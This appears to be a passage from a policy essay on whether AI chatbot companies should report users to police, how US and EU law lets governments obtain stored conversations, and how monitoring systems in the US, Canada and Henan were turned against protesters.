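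Under these incentives, US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, only about 4 per cent of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because banks have an interest in showing that the burden is pointless and investigators can search old reports years later. But a chatbot law should avoid creating a searchable store of reports on people who mostly did nothing wrong.

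The economist Előd Takáts argues in *A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'* that if the fine for missing a criminal is very large, banks will report transactions they barely suspect, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. Beyond some point, additional reports leave the authorities with less information. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. The same measures could work for chatbots, though it would be politically difficult after a school shooting to propose lower fines for AI companies that fail to report killers.

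One feature of the banking model worth copying is that reports go to specialists who can compare them with other information. A referral sent straight to a local police force may put armed officers at someone's door within hours, whereas a specialist office could first rule out harmless cases, such as people writing thrillers. The office would also build up a national collection of alarming conversations, so it would need strict deletion rules from the start.

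The European Union already has a narrower duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This excludes graffiti and most sit-ins, but the standard of evidence is low, since a suspicion is much less than a credible plan. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

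### A duty to warn

Therapists offer another model. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has reason to believe a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

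This duty is much narrower than a duty to report suspicion, particularly in the form California later adopted, which requires a serious threat against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify. The farmer and the analyst would both have met that test. A user who wrote for months about school shootings without naming a school probably wouldn't, so such a duty might have made no difference in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

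A chatbot company is less able than a therapist to carry out the duty. The therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions or arrange treatment. The company has a transcript, which may identify the victim only as "my ex". It would usually have to go to the police, who already knew about the threat in Tarasoff's case.

There is also some evidence that the duty can backfire. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, predicted that it would increase violence by discouraging patients from confiding in therapists. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such duties, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. This is a single study of an outcome with many causes, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But a therapist would want to hear the farmer's question about where his urge to kill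 came from, and people who expect a police visit will be less inclined to ask a question like that.

For now, letting companies decide whom to report, while requiring them to disclose how many reports they make and what comes of them, looks better than either mandatory model. A company can report a user who has named a victim and a date, and it isn't punished for not reporting other users. But a careless company could report nobody, and the public would find out only from the figures or from an attack.

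### Whether referral has stayed within catastrophic harm

Companies no longer limit police referrals to catastrophic harm, and OpenAI never did. Its earlier policy already covered an imminent threat to any other person. The two cases it publicised concern a man accused of planning to kill his son and a man who threatened his ex-girlfriend. Although the farmer also wrote about mass attacks, the specific plan that led to his arrest had one victim. Even a school shooting would cause far less harm than a biological weapon could, and a person needs no help from an AI model to carry out a shooting.

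Preventing a murder is still a good reason to call the police. The harm is grave enough to meet Ashworth and Zedner's condition for preventive measures, and most people would want a company to report a man who names the day he will kill a child. But this is a justification for ordinary policing. Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance depends on a technology that could destroy civilisation, so it does not justify reading a billion people's conversations to find jealous ex-boyfriends who might kill. A government that accepted such monitoring to guard against pathogens would have to justify these referrals separately.

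Neither publicised case involves lawful protest or damage to property. Reports are most likely to involve politics when they concern threats against officials, which OpenAI's April post mentions in the same sentence as mass shootings and bombing attempts. Someone who writes that a minister deserves to die may be planning a murder, or may be angry about the news. A reviewer who looks for a target, means and timing can set the message aside if it contains only a target. If the reviewer is instead assessing potential risk, they have to judge how dangerous the anger is, and may do so by reading what else the user has written about the government.

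## How governments obtain stored conversations

A government can demand someone's chat records from an AI company even if the company hasn't reported them. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the proof the government needs depends mainly on whether it wants to know who a user is or what they wrote.

### The legal routes in the United States

The main statute is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with telephone and email companies in mind. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it also covers chatbots. For over 20 years, courts have treated what people type into a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it.

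The easiest route is a subpoena, a written demand for records. It yields account details such as a user's name, email address and payment information, and officials have to show little more than that the records are relevant to an investigation. Many agencies can issue an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's signature (SAN, *How DHS is using a controversial legal tool to target critics*). The Department of Homeland Security has used such subpoenas against critics of immigration enforcement, and according to EFF, a digital rights group, it withdrew some after users or companies objected. A subpoena doesn't produce conversations, but officials may need only a name. If they have just the email address behind an anonymous newsletter, a subpoena can tell them who pays for the account.

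Investigators need a warrant to read conversations. A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may look for. OpenAI's policy for American authorities (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for anything a user typed or received. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy. Pfefferkorn points out that the company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", though the FBI used a warrant to get one suspect's Grok prompts.

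Investigators who don't yet have a warrant can tell the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a judge for this either. If the campaigner deleted her question about chlorine the day after the request, the company would still have a copy when the warrant arrived.

A company may disclose data without a legal order if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI asks officials to describe the emergency and explain why they have no time to get an order. The law doesn't require the company to disclose the data. The same exception allows companies to refer users to the police without being asked, and nobody outside the company checks either decision beforehand.

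National-security demands are the hardest to scrutinise. The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval by certifying that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or spying. It can use the letter to get limited information about a user's identity. The FBI may not investigate an American solely for speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects, but when it issues a letter, it decides for itself whether it has complied with that rule.

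The government can obtain conversations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If the target is in the United States, a court that meets in secret must normally find probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Section 702 of the act, which Congress renewed in 2024, also lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Secrecy orders usually accompany all these demands, so a user whose data went to an intelligence agency will probably never know. In ordinary criminal cases, OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it, so they can try to object in court.

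Police can also bypass the company by searching a suspect's phone. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years (summarised in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*, 2026). The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

### How many requests the companies receive

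The table shows how many requests from governments each company received, with the number that led it to disclose data in brackets.

| | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
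| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than its number of users grew. They are still rare, at fewer than one for every five million weekly users in the first half of 2026. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months (Anthropic, 2026), so a user is far more likely to be banned than to have a government request their content.

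In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 per cent of requests for account details and 83 per cent of requests for content. Anthropic disclosed data in response to 35 per cent of requests for account details and both requests it received for content. These rates are a poor measure of how firmly either company resists government requests, because a request that produced nothing may have been too broad or may have been for an account that didn't exist.

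OpenAI's 62 disclosures of content covered only 84 accounts, so authorities could not have searched large numbers of users' chats in those six months, at least through ordinary criminal process. The national-security figures are much less informative because the government allows companies to publish only ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for the same period, compared with 309 requests of all other kinds.

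### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed what *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) describes as the first known federal search warrant for user data from OpenAI. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and quoted some of his prompts and the answers.

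The agents gave OpenAI the text of the prompts and asked for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the user who had typed them. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet. The prompts were harmless (one asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek), but an unusual sentence can identify an account, just as an email address can.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited. The agents sought a single user whom they had good reason to suspect, and a mistake was very unlikely because the account had to match lengthy, specific text. But a company that can find the account that entered a particular prompt can probably also list every account that entered something similar.

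### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. If obtaining someone's records doesn't count as a search, the amendment doesn't apply, and users have only the protection of statutes, which Congress can change.

For a long time, Supreme Court precedent suggested that chatbot users would have no constitutional claim. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this "third-party doctrine" to the phone numbers a person dials.

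Courts later narrowed the doctrine. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that police need a warrant for emails stored with a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days or more of a mobile phone's location records. It reasoned that these records reveal far more than bank slips, and that people don't really choose to share them because they practically need a phone to live.

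*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, applied *Carpenter* to chatbots. Conversations can expose a person's thoughts directly, while location records only hint at them. The case for protecting conversations is weakened, however, because people choose to type their questions, whereas a phone records its location automatically.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since made that objection much weaker. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the bank. Google supplied anonymous location data for 19 users, then more data on nine of them, then the names of three. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery. The government argued that he had switched on Google's location service voluntarily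 and that collecting two hours of data was too limited to count as a search.

The Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. The majority reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, so people don't forfeit their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone. It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers. A chat history that the user can reread and delete seems to fit that description well.

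The ruling doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only location data and left *Miller* in place. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Google search histories still "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine", and a prompt is much like a search. But a conversation about a marriage or a political campaign is closer to a private letter, and lower courts would have some difficulty explaining why an email deserves more protection than such a conversation.

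### A demand for everyone who typed a prompt

A geofence warrant is a type of reverse warrant, which makes a company disclose information on every user who meets certain criteria so that the police can look for a suspect among them (Owens, 2026). A warrant for everyone who typed a given prompt would work the same way.

Police already do this with search engines. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) describes a sexual assault case in which police asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. The results led them to John Kurtz, whom a court found guilty of that assault and others. Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected his appeal in December 2025. According to Kim, in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*, the lead opinion found that people have no reasonable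 expectation of privacy in ordinary searches because using the internet is voluntary. Donohue (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, dissented on that point. *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument about voluntary use six months later, so the lead opinion's reasoning now looks doubtful.

The search that caught Kurtz was a good clue because few people would look up a private address in a particular week. Suppose someone sabotages the chlorine tank near the campaigner's home, and the police ask OpenAI for the names of everyone in the county who had asked about chlorine leaks. The list would include worried neighbours, chemistry students and most of her campaign. It might also include the saboteur, but almost everyone on it would be innocent. The police would have identified most of the campaign's members without meaning to, and an official who wanted to identify them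 could make the same request.

OpenAI's policy ought to stop a reverse demand, because it requires every demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which Pfefferkorn notes a reverse demand wouldn't do. But this is the company's own rule, and a judge could sign a warrant that conflicts with it.

Courts disagree on whether reverse warrants can be valid. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in another robbery case that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended searches the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Best Lawyers expects a reverse demand for chatbot prompts to meet the same objection, and suggests that the First Amendment's protection of free expression may be an even stronger defence. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the warrant's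 later stages unlawful, because the police could choose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The police had first asked for more data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

A ruling against these warrants would also help fewer people than it seems. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence, because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The other 18 people whose movements Google disclosed had no trial at which to object. If the police searched a protest movement's chats and charged nobody, a court might never get to rule on the search.

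Reverse demands can also multiply quickly once a company starts to comply. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* notes that police may continue to seek similar data from other companies.

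### Laws that make companies report and laws that make them search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not private companies. If OpenAI decides for its own reasons to scan everyone's chats, it needs no warrant, and it can report what it finds to the police. A government that wants mass monitoring might therefore try to have companies do it.

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but expressly says they don't have to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man who had used Yahoo and Facebook accounts to arrange child sexual abuse argued that this duty made the companies agents of the government. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" because companies remain free not to search. The court also accepted investigators' warrantless requests to preserve his accounts.

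A law that required AI companies to scan conversations would remove that freedom. In *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch restated the rule that a private party's search counts as the government's if the party "acted as an instrument or agent of the Government". The rule comes from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which federal regulations required railways to test staff for drugs after serious accidents and encouraged testing at other times. The Supreme Court treated both kinds of test as government searches.

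That label wouldn't automatically make compulsory scanning illegal. The Court upheld the warrantless railway tests because their purpose was safety, not collecting evidence. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant women for cocaine without their consent and passed the results to the police. A law requiring chatbots to block instructions for nerve agents would be closer to the railway case. If the law also required companies to send users' names to the police, it would look much more like the hospital's scheme.

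De Mello Barreto points out that a duty only to report might discourage monitoring, since a company that never looks has nothing to report. A government could counter this with heavy penalties for companies that miss an attacker. Companies could still legally decline to search, but doing so would be ruinous, and a court might have to decide how much pressure turns a private search into a government search. As long as the government stays below that level of pressure and doesn't order the scanning, it can receive the results of mass scanning without a warrant.

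A third kind of law would make companies keep records for the government to request later. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required this of banks, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto argues that the law survived partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction, the records had a clear connection to fighting crime, and officials still needed legal process to see them. He suggests a similar design for AI that would limit the records to signs of catastrophic misuse and ban using them for anything else.

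*Shultz* is less reassuring than this suggests. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the plaintiffs, feared that bank records would reveal its members and donors, but the Court called its claim premature. Two years later, *Miller* held that customers had no constitutional right to privacy in the same kind of records. Although Congress had required banks to keep them, the Court found that customers had given the information to the banks voluntarily. If a law requiring companies to keep chat records followed the same path, users' protection would depend on how far courts extend *Chatrie*.

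### Europe's limits on stored data, and how one of them loosened

American courts mostly ask whether the government may look at records that a company already has. The Court of Justice of the European Union also limits what governments may make companies store. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's communications data for six months to two years. This data showed whom people contacted, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court found it disproportionate to include people with no link to any crime. In 2016 it ruled that national governments couldn't impose similar blanket storage to fight crime, and that a court or independent body should normally approve access in advance.

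In 2020, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, the Court set out which aims could justify which kinds of storage.

| Aim | What a government could make companies keep |
|---|---|
| Protecting national security from a genuine, serious threat | Everyone's communications and location data, for a limited time |
| Fighting serious crime | The same data for targeted people or places; everyone's IP addresses |
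| Fighting any crime | Customers' names and contact details |

The Court allowed blanket storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, only for serious aims, because these addresses can reveal which websites a person has visited.

The group returned to court over a French agency that enforces copyright. Organisations representing rights holders collect the IP addresses of people who share films and music illegally. The agency asks internet providers who was using those addresses and sends the customers warnings. Someone who ignores repeated warnings can be prosecuted for failing to secure their connection, a minor offence with a maximum fine of €1,500.

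In April 2024, the Court nevertheless allowed the scheme, subject to conditions. It held that storing everyone's IP addresses is not necessarily a serious intrusion if providers keep them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can piece together a customer's private life. A government could then require providers to store the addresses for use in fighting crime in general. The agency could learn only who the customer was. It didn't need a judge's approval for its first two requests about a person, but an independent body had to approve a third before the agency could link the person's name to the files they had shared.

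The Court reasonably argued that an IP address may be the only way to trace someone who breaks the law online, and that without it whole categories of offence would go unpunished. The ruling didn't give authorities access to people's messages or browsing histories. But within four years, the Court went from reserving blanket storage of IP addresses for serious crime and security threats to allowing it against people who share films. It did so because it found that, with the right technical separation, the intrusion was less serious than it had previously held, not because it had decided that copyright was more important.

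A limit on chatbot data could loosen in the same way. Suppose a law lets companies keep flagged chats to catch people planning biological attacks, and gives the police access only for that purpose. An agency investigating vandalism could ask only for the name of the person who wrote a single prompt, and argue that disclosing a name is a minor intrusion. But the name would link that person to something they had written in private. The Court recognised a version of this problem in the copyright case, since the title of a shared file can sometimes reveal a person's political opinions.

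European users have one advantage over Americans, because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary requires Irish authorities to obtain a judge's authorisation even for account details. But the Court's rulings on storage only restrict what governments can force companies to keep. Anthropic could still hold a flagged chat for two years under its own policy, and the police could then ask for it.

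## Monitoring systems that were turned on protesters

Governments in the United States, Canada and China built monitoring systems to deal with spies, money launderers and a pandemic. Between 2020 and 2022, officials turned those systems on protesters. None of the three cases involved a chatbot, but courts or official investigators examined each one, which makes it possible to see how much officials had to change to use an existing system against protesters.

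### The FBI and the arrested protesters

The FBI holds raw data that the US government gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to find spies and terrorists. The data still includes irrelevant details about Americans, who might appear in it after writing to a foreigner under surveillance, for example. FBI staff can search it by name, phone number or email address.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) sets out the legal limit on these searches. A search must have an authorised purpose and must not be too broad, and the FBI must have a reasonable basis to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government had told the court that this was a high standard, but the FBI's written procedures didn't include all of it.

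On 19 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, FBI staff ran a batch search on 133 people whom police had arrested "in connection with civil unrest and protests" over the previous three weeks. The staff wanted to know whether the FBI held any damaging counter-terrorism information about these people, though they knew of no specific link between them and terrorism. The database and the rules for searching it had not changed. In May, staff had also searched for variations on the names of two political activist groups involved in organised protests.

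According to the 2021 order, the search of the 133 arrestees used data collected under the parts of the act that cover electronic surveillance, physical searches and business records. News coverage usually connects the search with a different part, Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad. McBrien (2023), for instance, mentions the arrested protesters in a summary of a later court opinion, which found that the FBI had improperly used the Section 702 database 278,000 times. The FBI did misuse Section 702 data in other political cases. McBrien describes a batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence* reports that an analyst ran 13 searches on people suspected of joining the Capitol riot of January 2021, so the improper searches were not limited to one side of politics.

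The 133 people could not have noticed the search. If it found nothing, it probably did them little harm, but a misleading match could have made someone arrested at a march look like a terrorism suspect.

Lawyers at the Justice Department, who check the FBI's searches, concluded that this one broke the rules and reported it to the court in April 2021. The FBI disagreed, arguing that police had arrested these people on a reasonable belief that they had committed an offence, so searching for them was likely to find evidence of a crime. By that reasoning, the FBI could search foreign-intelligence data for anyone the police arrest. In September 2021 the court rejected the argument and called the FBI's interpretation of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

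The same order describes two earlier safeguards that had worked badly. The FBI had required staff to explain in writing why a search for an American met the standard before they read any Section 702 messages it found, but staff mostly picked a broad justification from a menu. Congress had also required the FBI to get the court's approval before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. By September 2021, the government had never applied for this approval, although it had reported a number of cases in which the FBI broke the requirement.

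The FBI then made it harder to accidentally search the data and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches on one of its systems. The court doubted that this would be enough, since the lawyers might share the FBI's mistaken view of the standard. The court noted progress in April 2023, but EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) lists new violations, including a search on a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief's alleged civil rights violations. Congress wrote tighter approval rules into the statute when it renewed Section 702 in 2024, but those rules apply to Section 702 data, and the search on the protesters used other data.

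### Canada's frozen bank accounts

Canadian banks monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing. They report suspicious ones to FINTRAC, a government agency that oversees more than 24,000 businesses and passes intelligence to the police. According to officials' testimony in the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022), FINTRAC had no power to freeze money, and the criminal code left that decision to provincial courts, not the federal government. The officials also said the reporting rules did not cover crowdfunding platforms or some payment companies.

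In late January 2022, hundreds of vehicles drove to Ottawa to protest against vaccination rules for truckers and other pandemic measures. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) describes many peaceful participants, but also assaults, intimidation and a blockade that brought the city centre to a halt. Other groups blocked border crossings, including one in Alberta where police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder.

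On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act for the first time. Regulations that took effect the next day banned any public assembly that could reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace through, for example, serious disruption of trade. They also banned travelling to such an assembly or giving property to people taking part.

An accompanying economic order required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to freeze the accounts of anyone involved "directly or indirectly" in these activities. The companies had to keep checking whether their customers were covered, and to report those customers' property and transactions to the RCMP (the national police) or the intelligence service. Breaking the order was a crime. The court pointed out that the regulations covered someone who simply gave food or water to a peaceful protester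 while others blocked traffic.

The order also extended the money-laundering rules to crowdfunding platforms and payment companies. This extension hardly took effect, because registration normally takes about 30 days and FINTRAC had not formally registered a single new company when the order ended. The order worked immediately at banks, which needed only names because they already knew who their customers were and could stop their payments.

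The RCMP supplied most of those names. It gave financial companies information about roughly 57 people and organisations, and the companies froze about 257 accounts. The finance department, whose count included credit cards and lines of credit, reported about 280 frozen financial products holding C$8 million. Companies began lifting the freezes on 21 February and finished by 24 February, so nobody lost access for more than about nine days under the order. Bankers told a House of Commons committee that some accounts stayed frozen because of separate court proceedings. The order made no exception for joint accounts, so it could also cut off a protester's spouse who had stayed at home.

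Banks also had to find protesters among their customers, but the order didn't explain how. The RCMP suggested that they "leverage the news" and look at social media. The Federal Court of Appeal found this advice "troubling in the extreme".

The House of Commons voted to confirm the emergency on 21 February. The government revoked it two days later, after police had arrested 196 people and cleared the streets. A public inquiry, which the act requires, concluded in 2023 that the situation had met the legal threshold. But the Federal Court ruled against the government in January 2024, and the appeal court agreed in January 2026 that ministers had lacked reasonable grounds to declare the emergency.

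The appeal court held that freezing an account was not a "seizure" under Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, because that protection covers privacy, not property. But it found the information-sharing unconstitutional. The order had "effectively deputized" the banks as agents of the police, without a warrant or any way for customers to challenge the decision. The court suggested that the government could have barred the police from using the bank data to prosecute protesters, or required a judge's permission first. On this reasoning, a government that ordered a chatbot company to suspend protesters' accounts might not violate their privacy rights, but it probably would if it also demanded their conversations without a warrant.

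These rulings may be overturned. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal, according to the court's case page, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government's main written argument is due in February 2027, and the court has not yet set a hearing date.

### Red health codes in Henan

During the pandemic, people in China carried a health code on their phones. A green code let them travel and enter public places, while a red one marked them as a health risk and kept them off public transport. Cao (2022) reported in *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* that Henan province had regulations on managing the codes for epidemic control, and that officials who abused them faced punishment.

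In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw cash. Over the following months, hundreds of people travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. In June, many depositors found that their health codes had turned red, although they had come from places with a low risk of infection. Patricia Thornton, a scholar of Chinese politics, describes passengers whose codes changed when they scanned in at a Zhengzhou station exit, and who could not leave as a result.

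The city's investigators found that two officials in the epidemic command centre made the decision. Their department handled "social governance", and one was also a senior Communist Party official for political and legal affairs. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that they asked two other officials and a manager at the city's data company to make the depositors' codes turn red when scanned in Henan. The app then handled the depositors like anyone else with a red code, so a guard at a station gate could enforce the decision without knowing that it had nothing to do with the virus.

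The officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere, some as far away as Shandong and Liaoning provinces, so the codes also affected people who had not yet joined a protest and might never have.

Publicity forced the city to respond quickly. Depositors complained on social media, and *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the story to readers abroad on 15 June. The city opened an inquiry two days later. On 22 June it announced punishments for four officials and a data-company executive, according to Caixin Global's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022). The more senior of the two decision-makers lost his post, and his deputy was demoted.

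The inquiry found that the pair had acted "without authorization". Outsiders can't check this, because the investigators belonged to the city's disciplinary authorities, which had an interest in blaming a few individuals. In early July, after the punishments, depositors reported that their codes had turned red again. When Feng called the city's hotline for *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022), an official confirmed that the authorities had received such reports. Thornton writes that police and men in white shirts beat many of the depositors who did manage to protest, and that dozens went to hospital.

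### How little had to change

| | United States, 2020 | Canada, 2022 | Henan, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials changed | The list of people to search for | The rule on whose accounts to freeze and report | The data on 1,317 people |
| People targeted | 133 | About 57 people and organisations | 1,317 |
| Could they tell? | No | Yes, once a payment failed | Yes, from their phones |
| When the public learned of it | After almost three years | Immediately | Within days |
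| First outside ruling | After 14 months | After 23 months | None; the city investigated itself |

In each case the expensive work was already done. The FBI had its database, Canada's banks had verified their customers' identities, and people across Henan were used to showing a health code at the station. Officials could target protesters by adding names, issuing an order or entering false data, which took days at most. A government that had to build such a system first would need money and time, and opponents could object before it was running.

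The cases also differ in how quickly people could object. Depositors could photograph a red code and post it, and a Canadian whose card stopped working could call the bank or a lawyer. The arrested Americans saw no sign of what the FBI had done, so correcting it depended entirely on inspectors inside the government and a court that usually meets in secret. Of the three, the FBI case most resembles AI misuse monitoring, because chatbot users generally aren't told when a reviewer reads their conversations.

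Even the quick corrections came too late to help the protests. The depositors stranded at the station in June had already missed their gathering by the time the inquiry released its findings. The Canadian rulings may restrain a future government, but the first came almost two years after the convoy had left.

### Breaking a limit and changing it

Officials in the United States and Henan broke rules that were still in force, whereas the Canadian government changed the rules and the banks complied. Safeguards that catch rule-breaking can be useless when a government changes the rules.

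An inspector with access to the search logs can catch someone who breaks a rule. This worked, slowly, at the FBI, where inspectors could compare each search with a standard and point out that it failed. It helps if inspectors work outside the agency they inspect, because the FBI's managers defended the search after the Justice Department had objected to it. Penalties matter too, though the red codes returned within weeks of the punishments, which suggests that penalties don't deter everyone.

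The FBI case also shows how an agency can weaken a limit without openly defying it. Its managers interpreted "evidence of a crime" so loosely that any arrest would satisfy the standard. If the FBI had had the final say on what the phrase meant, its own audits would have found nothing wrong. A rule limiting an AI company's monitoring to "serious threats" would have the same weakness if the company alone decided which threats were serious.

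An inspector checking a Canadian bank's account freezes in February 2022 would have had to pass the bank if it had frozen the accounts the order covered and reported them promptly. A bank that refused because it thought the order unconstitutional would have risked prosecution and waited almost four years for the appeal court to agree. Bavaria's detention of climate activists is a similar case, since parliament had already lengthened the custody that police used.

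Protection against a changed rule has to come from limits on whoever can change it, and Canada had several. The Emergencies Act defines an emergency narrowly and requires Parliament to consider the declaration, with a public inquiry afterwards. Judges could review the decision against both the act and the constitution. These protections probably helped keep the episode short and certainly made it public, but they did not prevent it. The Commons supported the government, and the inquiry and the courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

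Other countries can't count on their judges to do the same. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the appeal ruling in Administrative Law Matters, notes that courts in common-law countries have usually deferred to governments that declare an emergency. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes Canada as an exception to a broader drift towards emergency rule.

The remaining protection is to keep less data that a new rule could reach. An order to freeze protesters' accounts only works if banks know who owns them, and banks have good reasons to know. A chatbot company has more choice about whether to keep months of conversations under a verified name. If it has deleted them, a change in the law can only affect future conversations.

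### What known abuses can prove

The three cases show that a system's original purpose doesn't guarantee that it won't be used against protesters, and that the risk isn't confined to dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) supports the second point with a broader comparison of six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found features that help authoritarian practices, such as the reuse of administrative data for policing and weak safeguards, under both democratic and autocratic governments, though in different combinations. The researchers had expected these features to vary significantly between types of government.

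Sania and colleagues also found that responsibility becomes harder to assign when several organisations share a system. In Canada, for example, a finance official told Parliament that the government had not frozen any accounts, because the banks had made those decisions. The banks had relied mainly on names from the RCMP, and the order obliged them to act. Each of these statements is accurate, but a protester with a frozen account would have struggled to work out whom to blame.

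This evidence doesn't show how likely a monitoring system is to be used against protesters. The cases were chosen because officials had used the systems that way, without counting how many systems exist, and three abuses would be alarming among 30 systems but fairly reassuring among 30,000. Sania and colleagues' selection has a similar limitation, since they picked systems that they could classify as tools of surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and that had enough public documentation to study.

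Many monitoring systems have no documented political use. Card companies have screened payments for fraud for decades, and online services have long compared uploaded images with known child abuse material, but neither practice is widely known for being used against protesters. Canada's financial monitoring had operated for about twenty years before the convoy, and FINTRAC told Parliament that its intelligence had contributed to more than 376 major investigations in the previous year. Even at the FBI, many improper searches were unrelated to politics. Staff searched for murder victims and their relatives, defence contractors and people they hoped to recruit as informants. These searches look more like carelessness than a campaign against dissent, although careless staff may search for protesters too.

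Counting known cases can also understate the risk, because people who are monitored in secret are unlikely to complain and many abuses may never come to light. A better study would take every system of one kind, such as the health codes of all China's provinces, and follow each from its launch, whether or not a scandal occurred. That would supply the missing total number of systems, but the study would still miss abuses that officials hid. For example, a similar study of intelligence databases in 2022 would have missed the searches on the 133 arrested protesters, which were not yet public.

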